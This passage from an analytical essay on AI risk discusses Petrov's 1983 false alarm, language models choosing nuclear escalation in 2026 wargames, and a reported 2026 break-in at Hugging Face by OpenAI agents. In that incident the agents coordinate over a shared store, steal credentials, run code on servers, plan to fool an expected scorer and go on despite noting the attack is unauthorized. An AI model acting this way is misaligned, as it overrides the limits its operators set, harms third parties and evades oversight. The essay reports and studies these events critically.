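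Some invented numbers show why his reasons were good ones. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given night is 1 in 100,000, the system catches 99% of real attacks, and it gives a false alarm one night in 1,000. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is real is

(0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 1%.

Even with a good detector, nearly every alarm is false because real attacks are so rare. Suppose only one real attack in a hundred would begin with as few as five missiles, while false alarms typically show that few. The chance that a five-missile alarm is real then drops to about 1 in 10,000. A program could do this calculation, but only if someone had given it the figures, including how often a real attack would start so small. Petrov inferred from the purpose of a first strike that a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few missiles.

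Designers can write rules only for the situations they think of. A rule to ignore small attacks, for example, would have worked in 1983, but it would have failed in November 1979, when data from a training exercise got into the live American warning system and the screens showed a full-scale Soviet attack.

### What historians dispute

Accounts differ on what Petrov did next. According to NTI's *Russian systems show several missiles inbound from the United States*, he decided not to report the readings to his superiors. In other accounts, the computer had already sent the alarm up the chain automatically, and he telephoned the next command centre to insist that it was false.

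Accounts also differ on how much Petrov prevented. The US National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* records that he became known as "the man who saved the world from nuclear war". Sceptics reply that Soviet forces were not organised to fire on a warning, but to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. At least three more levels of command would have assessed the alarm, and even if all of them had believed it, they would at most have issued a preliminary order to ready the missiles. Nobody would have launched until warheads exploded on Soviet soil. If the sceptics are right, Petrov was brave and correct, but he probably did not prevent a nuclear war.

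The sceptics' version fits the argument about delegation quite well. On their account, the world was safe that night because Soviet planners had never let the satellites trigger a launch. If they had, the Soviet Union would have launched missiles at a country that had fired none. The American warning system would then have detected a real attack, and the United States, unlike the Soviet Union, was prepared to launch before the incoming missiles landed. We can't know how far the exchange would have gone.

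But the same facts count against treating 1983 as evidence that such a disaster is likely. The warning system was new and imperfect, and the people in charge did not give it the power to launch weapons.

### An accident that needs neither ability nor motive

In general form, a delegation accident goes like this:

1. People give a system a decision that could destroy humanity if it goes wrong.
2. The system meets a situation that its makers did not foresee, and misjudges it.
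3. It has no grasp of the stakes that would make it stop, and nobody else stops it in time.
4. So the catastrophe happens.

Marcus's warning about armies that pick targets with an AI that makes things up is a small version of the same argument.

Someone can accept this argument and still believe that a machine without understanding could never plan a campaign, deceive an engineer or invent a weapon. People have already built and fuelled the missiles and chosen the targets, so the machine only has to send a signal. A critic could extend the ability premise to cover sending a signal, but would then be claiming that even a switch cannot close without understanding what it does. The premise is plausible only for abilities that this accident doesn't require.

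The motive premise can also be true, because it covers only what a system does *by itself*, and people have connected this system to an arsenal. Searle could have accepted every step of this argument.

The speaker's reason for saying that the machine doesn't understand is therefore part of her argument that it is dangerous, so it doesn't make her inconsistent. That reason is step 2 if she says the machine cannot cope with unfamiliar situations, and much of step 3 if she says it has no idea what its outputs mean.

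The understanding the machine lacks in this story is mostly functional. A warning computer with a good model of how wars begin might have avoided the 1983 mistake even if it felt nothing, while feeling dread would not have prevented the mistake without such a model. "Grasping the stakes" can also mean something functional, such as demanding far stronger evidence before an irreversible action.

Understanding makes a machine safer when it is trying to do what its makers want, but not in every case. The paperclip machine that hides its plans is more dangerous because it understands its owner. And people would probably let a warning computer decide more if it understood more.

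### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A language model might seem much more likely to notice what is at stake in a crisis than a 1983 warning computer, because it can discuss the crisis at length while the computer could only sort signals. Two studies from 2026 tested how language models behave when they make the decision.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. They then simultaneously chose what to announce and what to do, and the announcement didn't have to match the action. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a choice with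 a more drastic one, and the opponent couldn't tell that this had happened.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one and a wider nuclear campaign in the other, and the accident rule escalated both to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all of those against other models. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won three quarters of the games.

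These results are hard to explain if the models understood nothing. Payne found that they often predicted their opponents well and sometimes deceived them. They also treated the step from conventional to nuclear weapons as special, but this rarely stopped them from taking it. Payne suggests that human leaders may hold back partly out of fear, which the models lack. If so, the absence of conscious understanding could matter after all. But he also suggests that human leaders may never have faced enough pressure to abandon their restraint. And Claude never chose all-out war, so a model can keep to some limits whether or not it feels anything.

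The set-up probably accounts for part of the violence, because somebody had to win these games and players in some scenarios were told that the opportunity might not come again. No humans played the same games. In an earlier wargame about a conflict between the United States and China, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts and found that the models could be more aggressive.

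Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used single questions instead of games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on how far to escalate a crisis. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V3.2, recommended a course of action from a fixed list. The researchers asked each question five times, in shuffled order, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, and Claude never did. The models recommended threatening to use them 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model.

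The two studies' results are closer than they look, because 95% is a share of games and 2% is a share of answers. Payne's games averaged nearly 16 turns with two decisions each, or about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used in about 47% of games (1 − 0.98³¹). The rest of the gap is presumably because each side was reacting to an opponent who kept escalating.

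For anyone thinking of delegating a decision, the most worrying result in the second study is how inconsistently the models answered. A model's five answers to the same escalation question all agreed only 43% of the time. On 24% of these questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike on some runs and something non-nuclear on others. For DeepSeek the figure was 42%. Jensen and colleagues ran the models at a setting that allows random variation. An operator could reduce that variation, which would make the answers more consistent but no better reasoned. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on these questions and also recommended nuclear use the most often.

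The models' answers also varied with things other than the crisis. They chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though Jensen and colleagues note that some such differences may be sound strategy. They also cite work by Touchent, who found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese rather than English, which is harder to defend. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers for comparison, and experts might well disagree with one another. Still, one would hope that a single expert, asked the same question five times in an afternoon, would not propose a nuclear threat twice and something else the other three times.

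### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons. The table lists their statements, taken from the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, and their votes on a December 2025 UN resolution that demanded human control over nuclear command systems, including any that use AI.

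| State | Position on human control | UN vote |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions (May 2026) | Against |
| United Kingdom | "Human political control" at all times (June 2022) | Against |
| France | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing a decision (August 2022) | Against |
| Russia | Human judgement plays a decisive role (2026) | Against |
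| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Abstained |
| India | Decisions will remain under human control (February 2026) | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Supports the principle and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it | Abstained |
| Israel | None listed | Against |
| North Korea | None listed | Against |

The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. No nuclear-armed state supported it. Three abstained, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, and the other six voted against. A vote against doesn't mean a government wants machines to launch missiles. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the American delegation objected to a related resolution because it feared a "global governance regime" for AI.

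In Lima in 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reported. In November 2026, after Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary said the two had agreed that AI should not authorise major military operations on its own. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how this would work or who would check. Earlier that autumn, the two countries had agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes these arrangements as ways to build confidence, with no means of enforcing or verifying them.

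The Soviet system of 1983 would have met the terms of the Lima statement, because people kept the decision to launch while a computer assessed the evidence. The American, British and French commitment of 2022 goes further, since it also covers actions that inform a decision. But there is no agreed definition of how AI may contribute. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* cites the researcher Lora Saalman, who sees signs that the US and China are bringing AI further into nuclear-related systems.

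### Whether this is a threat from AI, and whether it is existential

If a warning system misfires and a war follows, the system is one of the causes, even though the people who installed it are certainly to blame. Similarly, when a garage knowingly fits faulty brakes, the garage is at fault, but the brakes still cause the crash. A critic may say that in all these cases the threat comes from the people who delegate, but calling the system a threat doesn't excuse them.

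The critic has a point that the scenario requires little AI. Noema argues that nuclear accidents are more likely with flawed, less intelligent systems, and mentions the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, which runs on a few conditions stored on a tape. If a tape is enough to cause the disaster, it is odd to say that AI poses the danger. Someone who worries about delegation accidents should probably say that nuclear weapons pose the threat and that AI could make it worse by giving people a reason to automate decisions they would never have entrusted to a tape.

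A more serious objection is that Noema also describes these accidents as a way to kill "potentially even millions", and treats human extinction as a separate matter. The United States and Russia each deploy about 1,700 warheads, according to BusinessLIVE, and a full exchange would kill an enormous number of people at once. Smoke from burning cities might then block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. Even so, some people would quite likely survive, as Marcus has argued, and nobody knows whether they could ever rebuild. The existential claim requires only a real possibility that they couldn't, but anyone confident that they could should call an accidental nuclear war a catastrophe rather than an existential threat. The general argument would still apply if people built and automated a more lethal weapon.

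### Whether anyone would hand over the decision

The remaining objection is that people won't give this kind of power to a system they know to be unreliable, and the Soviet planners didn't. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* says that fully autonomous nuclear weapons are "not terribly likely", because control of nuclear weapons is the last thing leaders would hand to a machine, and that Biden and Xi's pledge was therefore easy to make. If so, step 1 of the argument rarely or never happens.

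The common answer is that fluent output leads people to trust it more than they should. The computer in 1983 could only turn a screen red, whereas a language model gives reasons in the vocabulary of the people it advises. On the turn that ended in all-out war, GPT-5.2 had described its strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". The models in the second study also gave a short reason with each answer, including the many answers they would contradict on another run. An adviser who asked only once would see a single recommendation with a sensible-looking reason, and no sign that the next run might recommend the opposite.

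This answer is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Neither study measured whether anybody believed the models. The automation bias experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite involved only data labelling. Officers in charge of nuclear weapons have far more reason to be careful, as Petrov was when he distrusted the satellites. People have also had several years to learn that chatbots make things up.

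The dangerous system will have worked for years, so people won't know that it is unreliable. Nobody noticed the Go program KataGo's weakness for years, even though it meets new opponents far more often than a warning system meets a real emergency. Tests help only with the failures that somebody thought to test for. The designers of the Soviet warning satellites were proud that a computer made the assessment instead of people, and they had presumably tested it.

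A machine's mistake can also matter when people keep the launch decision. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) calls keeping a human in the loop necessary but "woefully insufficient". It quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's centre for AI, warning that using AI to combine many sources into one picture of events "may create false confidence" in the information that reaches leaders. Such false confidence is much more likely than a fully automatic launch, and less dangerous, because a person can still refuse. But Petrov had a separate radar to compare with the satellites. An officer who receives both through the same program's summary loses that check, and may have only a few minutes to notice that it is missing.

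## The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents

The Go programs and the simulated leaders acted in closed worlds whose rules others had set. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, hundreds of its AI agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. (An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop, giving commands to a computer and reading the results.) The break-in was skilled and harmful, and it tests the ability premise on an open-ended task. It also reopened the argument about whether such systems understand anything.

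### What the agents did

The two fullest accounts came out on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour and drew on about 1,300 transcripts, which include the text an agent writes to itself while it works out what to do.

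The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to get a hidden string of characters, the "flag", and submit it as proof. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant the agents to work in isolation. The test's designers estimate that the flaw doesn't lead to the flag in 30% to 40% of the programs. Agents with these impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some discovered they could leave messages for each other in a store of software they all used.

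About 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model of similar scale, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

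The agents ran their own code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, obtained some of the company's credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI detected the activity on 19 July, although a monitoring tool had raised an alarm on 27 June about an earlier run of the same test. The staff on call that day advised there was no need to stop it.

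Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task and could have earned a perfect score by submitting the results. They held back because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such scorer. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

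The evidence for that motive is a set of labels that an AI system gave to 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several reasons for joining. The system labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as looking for solutions or for records of other runs, and 21 as wanting to help their fellow agents. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the labels carefully.

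### The words people used

The investigators use the words "wanted", "believed" and "knew" throughout their account. OpenAI's technical report is more restrained and calls the actions a "byproduct" of the models' attempts to solve the test. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was much more dramatic, describing three successive AI civilisations whose members even sacrificed themselves for each other.

Some agents did ruin their own chances of passing to run experiments for the others. But one researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain much of this behaviour. Ann Dooms, a professor in Brussels, criticised Patel's account as anthropomorphic. More broadly, the columnist Parmy Olson argues in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) that words like "understanding" and "wanting" can introduce unstated assumptions about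 sentience, and that talk of a conspiracy distracts from OpenAI's own failures. The writer Venkatesh Rao describes a dispute over the enormous amount of text the agents produced, in which some people see a machine civilisation and others see an ordinary lapse in security.

For the charge of inconsistency, it matters how literally one takes "the agents knew what they were doing". There are three possibilities.

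| What is true of the agents | "AI understands nothing" | "Only something that understands could do this" |
|---|---|---|
| They understood what they were doing | False | Not tested |
| They did not understand it | True of these agents | False |
| "Understood" is a handy word for predicting them and settles nothing more | Undecided | Undecided |

### If the agents understood

There is decent evidence that the agents had understanding in the functional sense. Many could tell what they had permission to do. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. A third, which had gained access to an email account, asked on the message board whether it should write to the owner of a dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea, saying that it would be social engineering (tricking a person instead of a machine), and the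 agent that had asked obeyed.

The agents could also revise their explanations. When their working environments began to restart for no obvious reason, some agents attributed the restarts to a shortage of memory. That theory lost support after others reported restarts with plenty of memory free.

The same agents could also behave foolishly. One predicted the next wave of restarts from almost no data and was wrong. Another announced a risky plan, gave everybody about forty seconds to object, and took the silence as permission. Bode's *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired* quotes a report that the agents took inefficient routes, repeated completed steps, and produced large amounts of incoherent text.

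The evidence has another weakness. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, do much of the reading. It made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They worry that it made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were. So some of the evidence that a language model understood what it was doing is a summary written by a language model.

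An agent's written reasoning may also not accurately reflect its internal processes. A better test would be to alter its internal states and see whether its behaviour changes to match, as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude. But OpenAI has deactivated the main model, and even its own researchers can't access it.

Still, the agents found their way through unfamiliar servers, which they probably could not have done without some working model of how servers behave. They seem to have had a patchy functional understanding of computers. The break-in is not evidence for or against conscious understanding.

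The break-in is awkward for anyone who says that AI has no functional understanding and is also an existential threat, because it counts against the first claim. Suppose a man believes that the dog next door is blind and dangerous, and then learns that it can see. His mistake about its eyesight doesn't show that blind dogs can't bite, or that his two beliefs ever conflicted. Similarly, a critic who points to the agents' cleverness may have refuted the claim that AI lacks understanding, but he has given no reason to drop the claim that it is a threat. Someone who held both claims may well find AI more worrying if it does understand.

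### If they did not understand

In a PBS interview that Brangham and Norris published on 31 August, Gary Marcus was alarmed and still held that AI systems lack understanding. He said the systems are "getting stronger and more powerful", partly because people have added loops that make them try again until they succeed, but are "fundamentally not actually that smart". He said they don't understand what it means to be told not to steal credentials, and that the risk grows as people set more of them to hacking.

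Those remarks are consistent. Marcus says the agents don't grasp the prohibition, but the break-in required skill at getting into computers, which an agent can have without that understanding.

But his description of the flaw doesn't fit the transcripts well. In the same interview, Marcus read out a line in which an agent noted that it was attacking Hugging Face with leaked credentials and that this was "arguably unauthorized". He used it to argue, correctly, that OpenAI should have had a program watching for such lines. The line also suggests that the agent had connected its actions with the rule against them. Wijk and colleagues looked at a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often described their behaviour as unintended, though their ethical doubts rarely stopped them. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and went on, "However task impossible, peers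 doing it. We should continue." Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", which now looks doubtful.

METR's earlier questions to o3 did not settle whether the model had recognised its cheating at the time or only when asked. In this case, the agents wrote down their doubts as they worked, without being asked. They seem to have lacked enough motivation to obey the rule.

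Marcus could answer that a system can write "arguably unauthorized" without understanding it. If so, a system can break into a company and correctly describe its own misconduct while understanding nothing, so the ability premise is false for at least one serious kind of harm.

The writer Eryk Salvaggio takes a similar position in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*. He calls the agents "stochastic flocks", meaning many stochastic parrots. He grants that the newer models do more than repeat patterns from their original training text, because engineers also reward them for reaching answers that a computer can check. But he thinks they are still predicting words, and that talk of minds makes them seem much scarier than they are. He says what they do is "still worth worrying about".

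Salvaggio also points out that 1,200 agents aren't independent hackers. They are mostly one model run many times, so they may catch one another's mistakes or all make the same one. The imaginary scorer is an example of a shared mistake. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around it, and none of them established that it didn't exist.

His point about training suggests how far the break-in counts against the ability premise. Hacking is more open-ended than Go because the setting isn't specified in advance and the opponent's defences are hidden. But as in Go, an attempt usually works or fails immediately, and an agent can make thousands of them. Someone could give up the premise for break-ins and keep it for tasks where attempts are slow, feedback is poor, and people notice the failures.

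Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher quoted in Willison (2026), thinks that a freely downloadable model from 2025 could have done the same with the right software around it, and that people are surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had better defences. If he is right, the agents are less impressive, but many more people could obtain something just as harmful.

### If the words only predict behaviour

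One can also say that the agents "wanted" to learn about the scorer in the sense that a chess program "wants" a queen, without claiming anything more. Under Dennett's intentional stance, such a description only has to predict what the agents do next.

The idea that the agents wanted to learn about the scoring fits their behavior fairly well. If they had simply wanted the flags, they would have stopped once they could calculate them. If they had wanted to hurt Hugging Face, they would probably have destroyed things, yet an agent that could have deleted or restarted some of the company's machines chose not to. An agent that wanted to learn about the scoring should lose interest when a search turns up nothing relevant. The agent that had coordinated much of the cheating sent others to look for a link between Hugging Face's servers and the test, and it seems to have lost interest in the attack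 after they found none.

Someone defending a company can use this kind of explanation without deciding whether the agents have minds. Alan Woodward, an academic quoted in Scientific American, denies that the agents were really "running amok". That is also useful for a defender to know, because an attacker with a narrow aim leaves alone some things that an indiscriminate one would attack.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that talk of autonomy or intent is a "convenient framing" because it lets OpenAI escape responsibility and advertise its models as powerful. She is right that OpenAI could use it that way, but the framing doesn't excuse the company. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security, so better security alone may not be enough.

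None of this helps a critic show that the two claims conflict. If the word "understood" is only a tool for predicting what the agents will do, the break-in does not affect the first claim.

### People who were reassured

In 2024, Casey Newton accused Marcus of supplying phony comfort. In late July 2026, Newton found people who fit that accusation better among the replies to his Bluesky post about the break-in. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes some of them. One user called it a marketing pitch, another said that the only intent comes from the prompt, and a third said that the model isn't sentient and had learned from hacker stories.

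Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* finds good evidence that the breach was severe. It also remarks that Newton was upset by a handful of users, so these replies don't show what sceptics in general think. But two of the replies do infer that there is nothing to worry about because AI has no mind, an inference Marcus never made.

The reply about the prompt is a version of the motive premise, and the facts count against it. The agents had instructions to use only the intended flaw. Oli Buckley, a professor at Loughborough University whom Bode quotes, says the models didn't develop their own agenda but took the objective they were given too far. That description is fair, and it is close to what Stuart Russell warned about. The agents pursued a goal that people had given them, using means those people had forbidden. In response to the point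 about sentience, Newton says a company under attack probably won't care whether its attacker is sentient.

In February 2026, the newsletter of Emily Bender's podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, discussed an earlier story about scheming agents. The story was about Moltbook, a site where AI agents post messages to each other, and the newsletter argued that people who saw something emerging there were reading it into the text. That warning also applies to the message board in the Hugging Face case, since a reader may well find more fellowship in the agents' messages than was there. But some of the agents' text consisted of commands, which Hugging Face's servers carried out whether or not anybody read meaning into them.

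### From a break-in to an existential threat

Breaking into a company that hosts datasets is a serious crime when a person does it, but it is nowhere near enough to end civilisation. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence. The incident is a reason to think about the next one, but it doesn't show that the next one will cause serious harm, or how much. Newton's claim that a model which can break out of its cage "will soon be able to do a lot more" is the step that needs an argument.

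The attack gives some idea of how long a task such agents can complete. The agents found working Hugging Face credentials on the morning of 10 July and were running their own code on the company's servers by the following afternoon, about 30 hours later. Investigators reconstructed many of the times, so they may be slightly off. A bigger problem is that the figure is hard to interpret, because hundreds of agents were working at once and nobody has measured how long one agent alone, or a team of skilled people, would have needed. If Ptacek is right, the people might not have needed very long.

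Anyone arguing for the larger threat would have to explain how access to computers turns into the power to kill nearly everyone, and how the agents would keep that power once people fought back. The break-in provides little evidence about either. The agents had days to fail and try again because OpenAI wasn't watching them closely. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They found that the agents put a lot of effort into deceiving the automated scorer and rarely seemed to think about hiding from people. None of the agents tried to alert a human, and only a handful considered it.

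The attack ended without much of a struggle. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at once, probably because something outside the test shut them down. When Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day, one agent found its connection no longer worked, guessed that the service was overloaded, and decided to wait for it to recover.
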